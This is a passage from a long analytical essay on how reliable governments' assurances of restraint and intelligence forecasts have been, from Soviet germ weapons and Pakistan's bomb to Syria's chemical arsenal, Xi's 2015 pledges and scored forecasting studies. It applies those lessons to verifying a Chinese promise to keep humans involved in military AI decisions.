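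In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. London and Washington protested to Moscow. The journalist David Hoffman (2010) later published Kremlin papers showing that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while they rebuffed those protests.

The cover-up ended soon after the Soviet Union did. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had built a large programme to research and make germ weapons. Foreign experts examined autopsy tissue that local pathologists had saved and ruled out the tainted-meat explanation, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Meselson himself led a team of Russian and American researchers who interviewed survivors, studied public health records and concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility, The Moscow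 Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the facility.

American officials had been right about the programme for years, but they could neither prove it nor stop it. Because they doubted the Soviet promise, they at least did not tell the public to rely on it.

### Pakistan and the word "possess"

Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, assured the United States in the early 1980s that his nuclear programme was peaceful, but American agencies had evidence that it was not. In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in secret. Walters told him that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's efforts to buy weapons technology abroad, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era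 Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia denied everything. Walters reported home that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from a declassified memo that the State Department knew by June 1983 that Pakistan had an active nuclear weapons project.

Washington needed Zia because it was arming the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan through Pakistan. In 1984 some senators proposed stopping aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither had a bomb nor was developing one. Reagan could hardly have certified that, so his administration supported a weaker text, the Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in 1985. For aid to continue, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that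 American aid would reduce the risk that it would develop one.

Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified every year from 1985 to 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Within about a week of the 1986 certification, an American newspaper article, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, described intelligence reports that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress towards a weapon. An official told the paper that the administration still had "serious concerns", and that nobody should take the certification as approval of the programme. Readers of the article learned far more about Pakistan's intentions than Congress could learn from the certification.

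Reagan had also asked Zia in 1984 not to enrich uranium above 5%, roughly the level of reactor fuel. (Bombs typically need about 90%.) State Department papers in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) show that officials then argued over whether to enforce this and other "red lines". By July 1987 Pakistan had crossed the enrichment line, according to a summary of government memos in the University of Maryland's digital archive. That month American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy a special steel used in enrichment machines.

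Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid under a separate law against nuclear smuggling. He thought the president would lose more credibility if he did nothing. But Secretary of State George Shultz recommended that Washington "now certify", according to the National Security Archive's summary of Adelman's November 1987 memo to Reagan, *Certification on Pakistan*. Reagan did certify, and the Archive concluded that his White House had used loopholes in American law to avoid imposing sanctions.

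All five certifications may have been literally true, because Pakistan could make bomb-grade uranium and had a bomb design but may not yet have assembled a weapon. The other half of the certification, that aid was reducing the risk, is harder to defend. The administration argued that aid gave it influence over Zia and that American weapons made Pakistan feel safe enough to do without a bomb. Pakistan did not test a weapon while the aid lasted, which fits the argument, but it crossed Reagan's red line while the aid was arriving.

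In November 1988 Reagan warned Congress that, as Pakistan's nuclear programme grew, a president might find it difficult or impossible to make the required judgment with any certainty. Bush nevertheless certified in 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, a few months after its new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, told Congress that her country neither possessed one nor intended to make one.

In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, and the aid stopped. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16 fighters that the United States could no longer deliver, and Senator Larry Pressler complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that they were still undelivered. American agencies had concluded that Pakistan had machined uranium into bomb cores during a crisis with India in 1990, which made the certification very hard to repeat. But Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan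 in February 1989, so Washington no longer needed Pakistan as much. Many Pakistanis believed that this was the real reason the aid stopped. Both probably mattered, but they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

That makes the certifications poor evidence in either direction. Reagan and Bush had a strong reason to read the question narrowly during the war, and Bush had much less to lose by reading it broadly after it ended. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a few weeks after India.

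### Syria's declared weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. They killed at least 1,144 people, according to a count cited in Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*, and other counts are higher. President Barack Obama threatened to bomb Syria. Under a US-Russian deal, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September and promised to declare and give up its whole chemical arsenal.

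This time the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent inspectors. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had removed the last of them by late June 2014. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, including some aboard an American ship, the *Cape Ray*. The inspectors eventually also verified that all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared were destroyed.

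But the inspectors were checking Syria's own list. If a government owns 1,500 tonnes and declares 1,300, inspectors can watch every declared tonne being destroyed and truthfully report that the job is 100% complete, while the government still has 13% of its arsenal. Inspectors can't calculate the real percentage without knowing the total, which a cheating government hides.

On television in July 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out", as quoted by PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. That was true only of the weapons Syria had declared. Obama described the same operation more carefully a month later. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Completion by the M/V Cape Ray* (2014), he referred to Syria's "declared" stockpile and said that serious questions remained about omissions and discrepancies in the declaration.

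PolitiFact rated Kerry's claim "Mostly True" at the time but withdrew the rating in 2017 because later events had proved him wrong (Greenberg 2017, *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons*). Its fact-checkers had noticed that the information was incomplete, but they relied on the inspectors' reports, which could only confirm the destruction of what Syria had declared.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, contradicted Kerry well before that. He told Congress in February 2016 that the intelligence agencies believed Syria had not declared its whole programme, according to Business Insider's *The US intelligence chief just acknowledged a major failure*. By then, inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a research centre near Damascus. Kerry later said that "we knew that Assad had kept some", according to *Kerry*, an article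 in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. If officials already knew this in July 2014, bad intelligence cannot explain Kerry's "100 percent" claim.

Even removing every declared chemical would not have been enough to prevent chemical attacks. International investigators concluded in 2016 that Syrian forces had used chlorine in attacks in 2014 and 2015. The convention lets countries keep chlorine because water-treatment plants need it, and forbids only its use as a weapon. Brian Finlay, president of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Greenberg that such chemicals can serve essential civilian purposes one day and be used in a terrible crime the next.

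On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria, killed at least 87 people, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW said in October that it was "confident" the Syrian government was responsible. It also judged that the sarin was most likely made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, which suggests Syria kept some of that stockpile back in 2014. Syria denied the attack and blamed rebel chemical stores. Russia vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate two days before the panel sent its report to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*.

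#### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Days later, the OPCW (2024) told its member states that it still had 19 unresolved issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration after 11 years of asking, and that Assad might have left significant amounts of weapons undeclared. The new government promised to help, and inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

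By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 places. Syria had originally declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in them. They also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance.

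That May the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of chemical munitions in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Inspectors are still searching, and in early November they identified what they think is equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to a speech by the OPCW's director-general reported by Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

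These finds prove that Assad's declaration was false, but not yet that he kept a large stockpile ready for use. The 42 bombs belonged to a category for unfilled munitions and related equipment, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*. Nobody has reported finding anything close to the 1,300 tonnes that Syria gave up. The 2014 operation probably removed most of the arsenal and was worth doing. If Kerry had claimed only that, he would have been accurate, and the public would have had less reason to be surprised by the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

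### Xi's two promises of September 2015

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping said at the White House, with Obama beside him, that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, which several of its neighbours also claim. China had been dredging sand onto seven reefs there and was building runways on some of them. Xi and Obama also agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal companies' secrets for commercial advantage.

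Xi had only stated an intention about the Spratlys, and he did not say what would count as militarisation. In February 2016, after China put anti-aircraft missiles on an island in the Paracels, a different group, Kerry wrongly said that Xi had promised not to militarise the South China Sea. China soon contradicted even Xi's narrower statement. By December 2016, commercial satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns on all seven of the Spratly outposts. In 2018 China added anti-ship missiles and long-range anti-aircraft missiles, which the Pentagon's 2019 report on Chinese military power called a violation of Xi's pledge. Beijing replied that it was entitled to defend its own territory and that defensive weapons were not militarisation.

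The White House published the hacking promise in writing, and the two governments agreed to hold regular ministerial meetings where each could raise complaints. Neither gained the right to inspect the other's computers. Obama did not vouch for Xi. He said in the Rose Garden that the question was whether actions would follow the words, and that the United States would be watching.

#### Counting break-ins

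Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the first detailed evidence in *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 hacking groups it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. FireEye had counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

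The decline was probably real. FireEye made its money from protecting companies against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to play them down. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that the company cut jobs that summer and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because cleaning up after a typical attack had become a smaller job. But FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mainly its customers', and hackers who had become more careful would also have been harder to count. Its monthly figures covered active break-ins, so a break-in that lasted six months was presumably counted six times. Some of the decline may therefore have come from victims removing hackers sooner.

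It is much less clear that the promise caused the decline. The numbers started to drop in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the promise. American intelligence officials largely agreed with this timing, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016). FireEye pointed to other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and shortly before Xi's visit the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions.

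The cause of the decline matters for predicting what a rival will do next. The decline might have lasted if Xi had decided that commercial theft was not worth the trouble. But if Chinese hackers were less active because their units were being reorganised, they would probably resume their thefts afterwards, whatever Xi had promised.

#### Proving who did it, and why

Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the 72 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. But it was hard to show that China had broken its promise, which covered only theft that the state carried out or knowingly supported for commercial advantage. China was still free to spy on governments and armies, and FireEye found that hackers often took data, such as navigation technology, that could help either a navy or a business. FireEye also doubted that Beijing directed all the groups to the same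 degree, since contractors, patriotic amateurs and criminals were active too.

*Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2016) reported that private experts had seen limited continuing activity from China but had not verified that the state was behind it or that anyone had used the data for commercial gain. Clapper said that the agencies would monitor China's compliance, but he did not say that China was complying.

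The hacking promise is the closest precedent for a promise about military AI. In both cases the activity is digital and the state can deny involvement. The same skills and software also have civilian uses, so finding them proves little. Hacking is easier to check, because a company that loses its secrets may notice and call in investigators, who can compare the intruders' tools with those from earlier attacks. A military decision that an AI makes without human review may leave no such clues for outsiders.

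The evidence still arrived slowly, as later American accusations show. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security company with stealing from several firms, including Trimble, an American maker of satellite-navigation equipment. They dated one of the thefts to January 2016, less than four months after the Rose Garden announcement. Private researchers had linked the men's company to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency, but prosecutors did not accuse the government in the indictment. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said that they had worked with the ministry. China denied the accusation.

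The promise may have held fairly well in 2016, when the advisers quoted by Reuters said it was holding, and failed by 2018. If the ministry was behind the Trimble theft, the promise may have failed within months. The ministry's role in the later cases fits the idea that hacking fell partly because the army was being reorganised, then rose again under a different agency.

China openly broke its promise about the Spratlys, even though anyone who bought satellite photographs could check it. It seems to have come closer to keeping its promise about hacking, at least for a time, although that one was far harder to check. One likely reason is that armed islands were worth more to Beijing than stolen blueprints. Another is that Obama had credibly threatened sanctions over hacking, whereas on the reefs the United States mostly protested and sent warships past. It did not penalise the Chinese companies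 that had built the islands until 2020.

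## How often are such forecasts right?

The failures over Cuba, the Soviet missile force and India don't show how often forecasts of restraint fail, because historians study those cases because the forecasts were wrong. When analysts correctly forecast that a country will not attack its neighbour, nobody holds an inquiry, and most readers soon forget the forecast.

This selection effect can be very large. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 forecasts that a rival will hold back, and 950 turn out right. Journalists and investigators write about 25 of the 50 failures and about five of the successes. Someone who read everything they published would see 30 forecasts, 25 of them wrong, and might conclude that the agency is wrong 83% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist who compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes, writes in Good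 Authority that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures but not the ordinary competence around them.

Analysts can also look better than they deserve. Anyone who trusted Moscow's 1972 promise to give up germ weapons could have claimed a perfect record for years, until others learned of the Soviet weapons programme. A good warning may also look like a mistake. In 1995 the United States warned of an Indian nuclear test, and a careless scorer would count that warning as wrong because no test followed.

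Abbot Smith, a senior colleague of Sherman Kent's on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, tried to calculate what share of the board's judgments had been right, but gave up. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he estimated that the board had made at least 25,000 judgments in nearly 20 years, and guessed that the vast majority were correct. He didn't think this was much to be proud of, because most of the judgments were too easy, and he compared the result to the batting average of a major-league baseball team playing amateurs.

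A judgment that looks easy may be the one that matters. Smith imagined an estimate from 1958 with a sentence beginning "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". Probably nobody would have questioned it at the time, but it would have been badly wrong, because the two countries soon fell out. Forecasts that a rival will keep holding back often appear in estimates in the same way, as background to another point the analysts are arguing about.

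### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American agencies overestimated Soviet missile deployment, the opposite of their mistake over Cuba. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. That December the agencies estimated that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs deployed by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. According to CIA historians, the actual number in 1961 was four.

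The US armed services all overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In August 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 by the following summer, while the Army and Navy expected about 50, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode.

| Forecast made | By | For | ICBMs forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
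| August 1960 | Air Force | mid-1961 | about 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | mid-1961 | about 50 | 4 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | mid-1965 | up to 1,200 | 209 |
| June 1961 | All agencies | mid-1964 | up to 400 | 209 |

*Sources: CIA; Bird and Bird. Joint estimates sometimes included dissents.*

The agencies had very little evidence. In their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range, so they reasoned from what Soviet strategy seemed to require and how Soviet factories usually worked. Army intelligence objected that the lack of identified sites was a reason to lower the forecast, while the other agencies treated it as insufficient evidence.

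Each service also had an interest in the answer. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat. Khrushchev encouraged high estimates by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Abbot Smith insisted that his bluff had not deceived the agencies, and attributed the high estimates to American missile experts' opinions about how many ICBMs a country could make after a successful test. But an internal CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint describes a June 1959 paper in which CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim as fact.

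Smith's explanation still accounts for much of the error. The experts estimated what the Soviet Union could do, but it had chosen to do much less. Its first ICBM was so cumbersome that in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. This was a kind of restraint, but they held back for convenience and were bound to do so only temporarily.

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. That summer, American intelligence agencies' estimates of the Soviet missiles already in place still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number at 10 to 25 launchers, which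 was still too high. The Air Force dissented and said there had been about 50 in the middle of the year.

By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. Its agencies had overestimated the Soviet missile force, but they went on to underestimate it for much of the 1960s, making both errors within ten years.

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Iraq denied having any of these weapons. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed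 most of its chemical weapons that year.

President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. Its members reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

For the nuclear programme, the agencies had relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, as experts at the Department of Energy had argued at the time. For biological weapons, they had relied on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked on mobile germ laboratories. For chemical weapons, analysts thought they saw more and more suspicious trucks in satellite pictures of Iraqi depots, but some of the apparent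 increase came from American satellites photographing those depots more often.

The commission blamed the agencies for collecting too little good information, analysing it badly and failing to tell readers how much of the case depended on assumptions. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the judgments, but acknowledged that the climate had not encouraged doubt. Bush had not authorised the commission to investigate how his officials used the intelligence.

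The analysts' assumptions came partly from the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had thought. Many analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In 2002, however, Saddam Hussein's government was largely telling the truth about what weapons it had. Officials can be as wrong to reject a rival's denial as to vouch for it, and in this case the error helped start a war.

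### Iran since 2007

In 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). Congress then asked for a new estimate with a public summary. The summary, published in December 2007, opened with a high-confidence judgment that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003, as quoted in the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*.

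The authors defined "nuclear weapons program" narrowly in a footnote. The term covered designing and building the weapon itself and secretly converting and enriching uranium, but not the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared to international inspectors. This left out a great deal, because producing the nuclear material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

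The agencies were less sure about what had happened since 2003. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007, and they thought it was at least keeping the option open. In the 2007 *National Intelligence Estimate*, they warned that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong. In a note published with the summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) said the estimate's ten-year outlook was better suited to assessing capabilities than intentions.

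The agencies did not publish their evidence, but officials told reporters at the time that it included intercepted conversations and notes in which Iranian officers complained about the order to stop. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) objected that the government had released the conclusion without the evidence and set back efforts to put pressure on Iran. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would change the way the summary described the programme, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort*. This was reasonable, because most people who read the first sentence would never reach the footnote.

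Another difficulty emerged in September 2009, when the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a hidden enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Secret enrichment fell within the narrow definition. Iran said the project began in the second half of 2007, just after the period the agencies had covered, but others suspected it had begun earlier.

Later evidence mostly supported the central judgment. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but found no credible signs of any after 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive. The documents confirmed that the programme had existed and had ended as an organised project, but they also contained plans to preserve some of the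 expertise and continue some of the research.

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was at its highest level and unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By June Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

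Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, saying that Iranian scientists were moving towards a weapon, and the United States joined in. Donald Trump told reporters that Gabbard was wrong. She replied that the press had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could make a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. Her two statements were compatible, since Iran could have had the capability without the intention. A president might reasonably have worried more about the capability.

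The war of 2026 made the argument harder to settle, because nobody can now find out what Khamenei would have done if Israel and the United States had left Iran alone. People who doubted the judgment were right that Iran's uranium stockpile had little plausible civilian use, and those who trusted it were right that Iran had gone more than 21 years without building a bomb before the first strikes.

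The 2007 judgment about Iran should probably count as correct as worded, but it misled anyone who took it to mean that Iran was getting no closer to a bomb. The American certifications that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear device would have misled readers in much the same way.

### Scoring 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Individual cases cannot give a rate, so some researchers have collected and scored every forecast of a certain kind. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In their internal drafts, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts. One was a forecast of restraint, giving a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

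Two experts from outside the analysts' division worked out what had happened. In 94% of the 1,514 forecasts, the analysts had given a probability above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that didn't.

Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If an analyst gives an event a 90% chance, the score is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The Canadians' average was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had scored political predictions for years.

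How impressive this is depends on how easy the questions were. If an event happens 1% of the time, an analyst can be right 99% of the time by always saying that it won't happen. The published figures imply that the events here happened either 40% or 60% of the time, but this doesn't show that the questions were hard, because Mandel and Barnes counted both actions and non-actions as events. If nothing changes, "the ceasefire will hold" counts as an event that happened, and "the army will invade" as one that didn't. An analyst who made equal numbers of such forecasts, and always bet on things staying the same, could score extremely well even though half of the events happened.

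The researchers had experts rate the questions' difficulty, then measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The analysts scored 0.966 on the easier questions and 0.913 on the harder ones, so they seem to have had real skill. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same pair collected 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. They again found no evidence that easy topics explained the results.

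Neither result gives an accuracy rate for "will not" forecasts, because the 2014 paper did not separate them from the others and the follow-up's abstract does not mention doing so. Such scores also give a missed war no more weight than a missed cabinet reshuffle. The Canadian analysts tended to be too cautious, and Mandel and Barnes found that reading every 75% as 90% and every 10% as zero improved the analysts' calibration on average. Applied to the forecast about an offensive war, however, this adjustment would lead a government to ignore a 1 in 10 risk. Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

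### Who would build the bomb?

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) is a better match for assurances of restraint. Miller examined close to 200 American intelligence judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries were seeking or would seek nuclear weapons. Most had a horizon of about ten years. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. In an online appendix, he scored forecasts that a country would not seek the bomb separately from forecasts that it would.

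| Period | "Will not" forecasts that were right | "Will" forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 14 of 32 (44%) |
| 1960–66 | 92 of 105 (88%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Both | 99 of 116 (85%) | 57 of 83 (69%) |

*Counts and combined figures calculated from Miller's percentages.*

About one "will not" forecast in seven was therefore wrong, which is still much better than guessing. Across all 199 judgments, countries held back about 63% of the time, so an analyst who always predicted restraint would have been right that often. The agencies did worse than this in 1957–58, when they expected far too many countries to want the bomb, and much better from 1960. Miller thinks they learned from their early mistakes. He considered whether spy satellites explained the improvement but found that they had mostly been aimed at other countries.

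When the agencies gave an event no chance at all, it happened in 3 of 36 cases, or 8%. With so few cases, the real failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 22%. The uncertainty is probably greater still, because the agencies judged the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan together account for 40 of the 199 judgments, and a single misunderstanding of either country could have produced several errors.

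A forecast can also be scored as correct when it was of little use. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, scored American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded its first nuclear device five years and four months later. Bollfrass noted that the prediction was literally correct, but a British minister who had relied on it would not have felt well informed.

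#### Too high or too low?

Researchers disagree about which way American agencies usually err. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a 2014 article, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates of 16 of 25 nuclear programmes with what later became known about them, and found that overestimates were the most common error. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, Montgomery reported by 2010 that the United States had overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of 16 countries. He argued that existing policy often distorted the analysis, and that warnings about North Korea, for example, grew more alarming as relations worsened.

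Bollfrass, by contrast, calculated in an article for Good Authority that American and British estimates had been correct well over 90% of the time. From the 1960s on, when agencies erred, they were ten times as likely to underestimate a programme as to overestimate it.

Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree partly because they counted different things. Bollfrass counted individual assessments, while Montgomery counted countries, so one bad overestimate could weigh as much as decades of accurate reports. Montgomery also chose countries thought to have pursued the bomb, which leaves out most of the countries that analysts correctly dismissed.

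Some of the marks may also change as more evidence comes out. Montgomery listed North Korea among the overestimates, and in Koch's article he doubted American warnings that it had a programme to enrich uranium. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern enrichment plant that its staff said held 2,000 centrifuges. American officials may have exaggerated when they first gave the warnings in 2002, but the warnings had some basis.

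### Forecasting tournaments

From 2011 a research agency serving the American intelligence community ran a tournament in which teams of outsiders forecast world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the most successful team. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, they and their colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others. The better forecasters tended to be more open-minded and to know more about politics. Training in probability and working in teams also helped.

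Participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by about 3% overall, particularly in the forecasts they felt surest about, and combining training with teamwork cut this to 1%. That is encouraging, since politicians tend to sound very sure when they give assurances.

But the 150,000 forecasts covered only 199 events, so they are not 150,000 separate tests. If a leader does something nobody expected, hundreds of participants get the same question wrong. The organisers also needed questions that would resolve fairly soon and whose answers were not obvious. A tournament like this is good for finding out who forecasts well, but it cannot show how often a great power keeps to a policy of restraint for ten years.

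### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured the accuracy of officials' public assurances, and none was about AI. Miller's 85% is the closest to a base rate, because it covers forecasts that a state would hold back from a weapon, usually over about ten years. It could be a rough starting point for assessing a clearly worded judgment by professional analysts about whether a country will start a programme, but it would be a mistake to apply it directly to what Bessent said about China after the Shenzhen meeting.

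Many of the countries in Miller's sample were American allies or friendly neutrals, such as West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden. The United States protected several and could put pressure on all of them. Analysts got 13 of 15 judgments on China right, but China was building a bomb for most of that time, so presumably few of those correct judgments forecast restraint. The sample therefore provides very little evidence of how often a powerful rival holds back when analysts expect it to.

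Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score. Miller had to drop 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because the agencies used words like "could" or "might". In the Canadian study, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had outcomes too ambiguous to score clearly, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely. A forecast about "a human being involved" in a "major" operation would probably have been among them. A nuclear test also settles most arguments about whether a country has sought the bomb, whereas a breach of the Shenzhen understanding might never be discovered.

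The length of the promise also matters. If an assurance has a 94% chance of holding for any six months, and each period is independent of the last, its chance of holding for ten years is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. That estimate is probably too low, because a country that has held back for years often has lasting reasons to do so. Miller's 85% over ten years implies a failure rate of only about 1.6% a year. But Bessent said "always", and studies of forecasts that expire after six months or ten years can't be used to estimate the chance of that.

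Even a long record of correct forecasts might mean little in this case. China has not fought a large war since 1979. An analyst who predicted each January that China would not launch a major operation without human involvement would be right every year that China launched no major operation, whatever its commanders planned to do in a war. A government needs to know whether those commanders would keep a human involved if a war began. Mandel and Barnes left out such conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the Canadian analysts' judgments. Abbot Smith explained that they are so hard to score because, if the condition never arises, nobody finds out whether the analyst was right.

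## Why do confident judgments of restraint go wrong?

When American agencies predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that a country would not seek the bomb, they were wrong about one time in seven. Some of the explanations that psychologists and political scientists give for such errors concern the people making the judgment. Others concern the rival, whose leaders may change their minds, hide what they are doing or not know what their own army is doing.

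### Mirror-imaging

In mirror-imaging, an analyst reasons that a rival would lose a lot and gain little from an act, so no sensible leader would do it, and forecasts restraint. The analyst may have excellent evidence about the losses, but he usually has to guess how much the rival values the gain, and he tends to use his own values.

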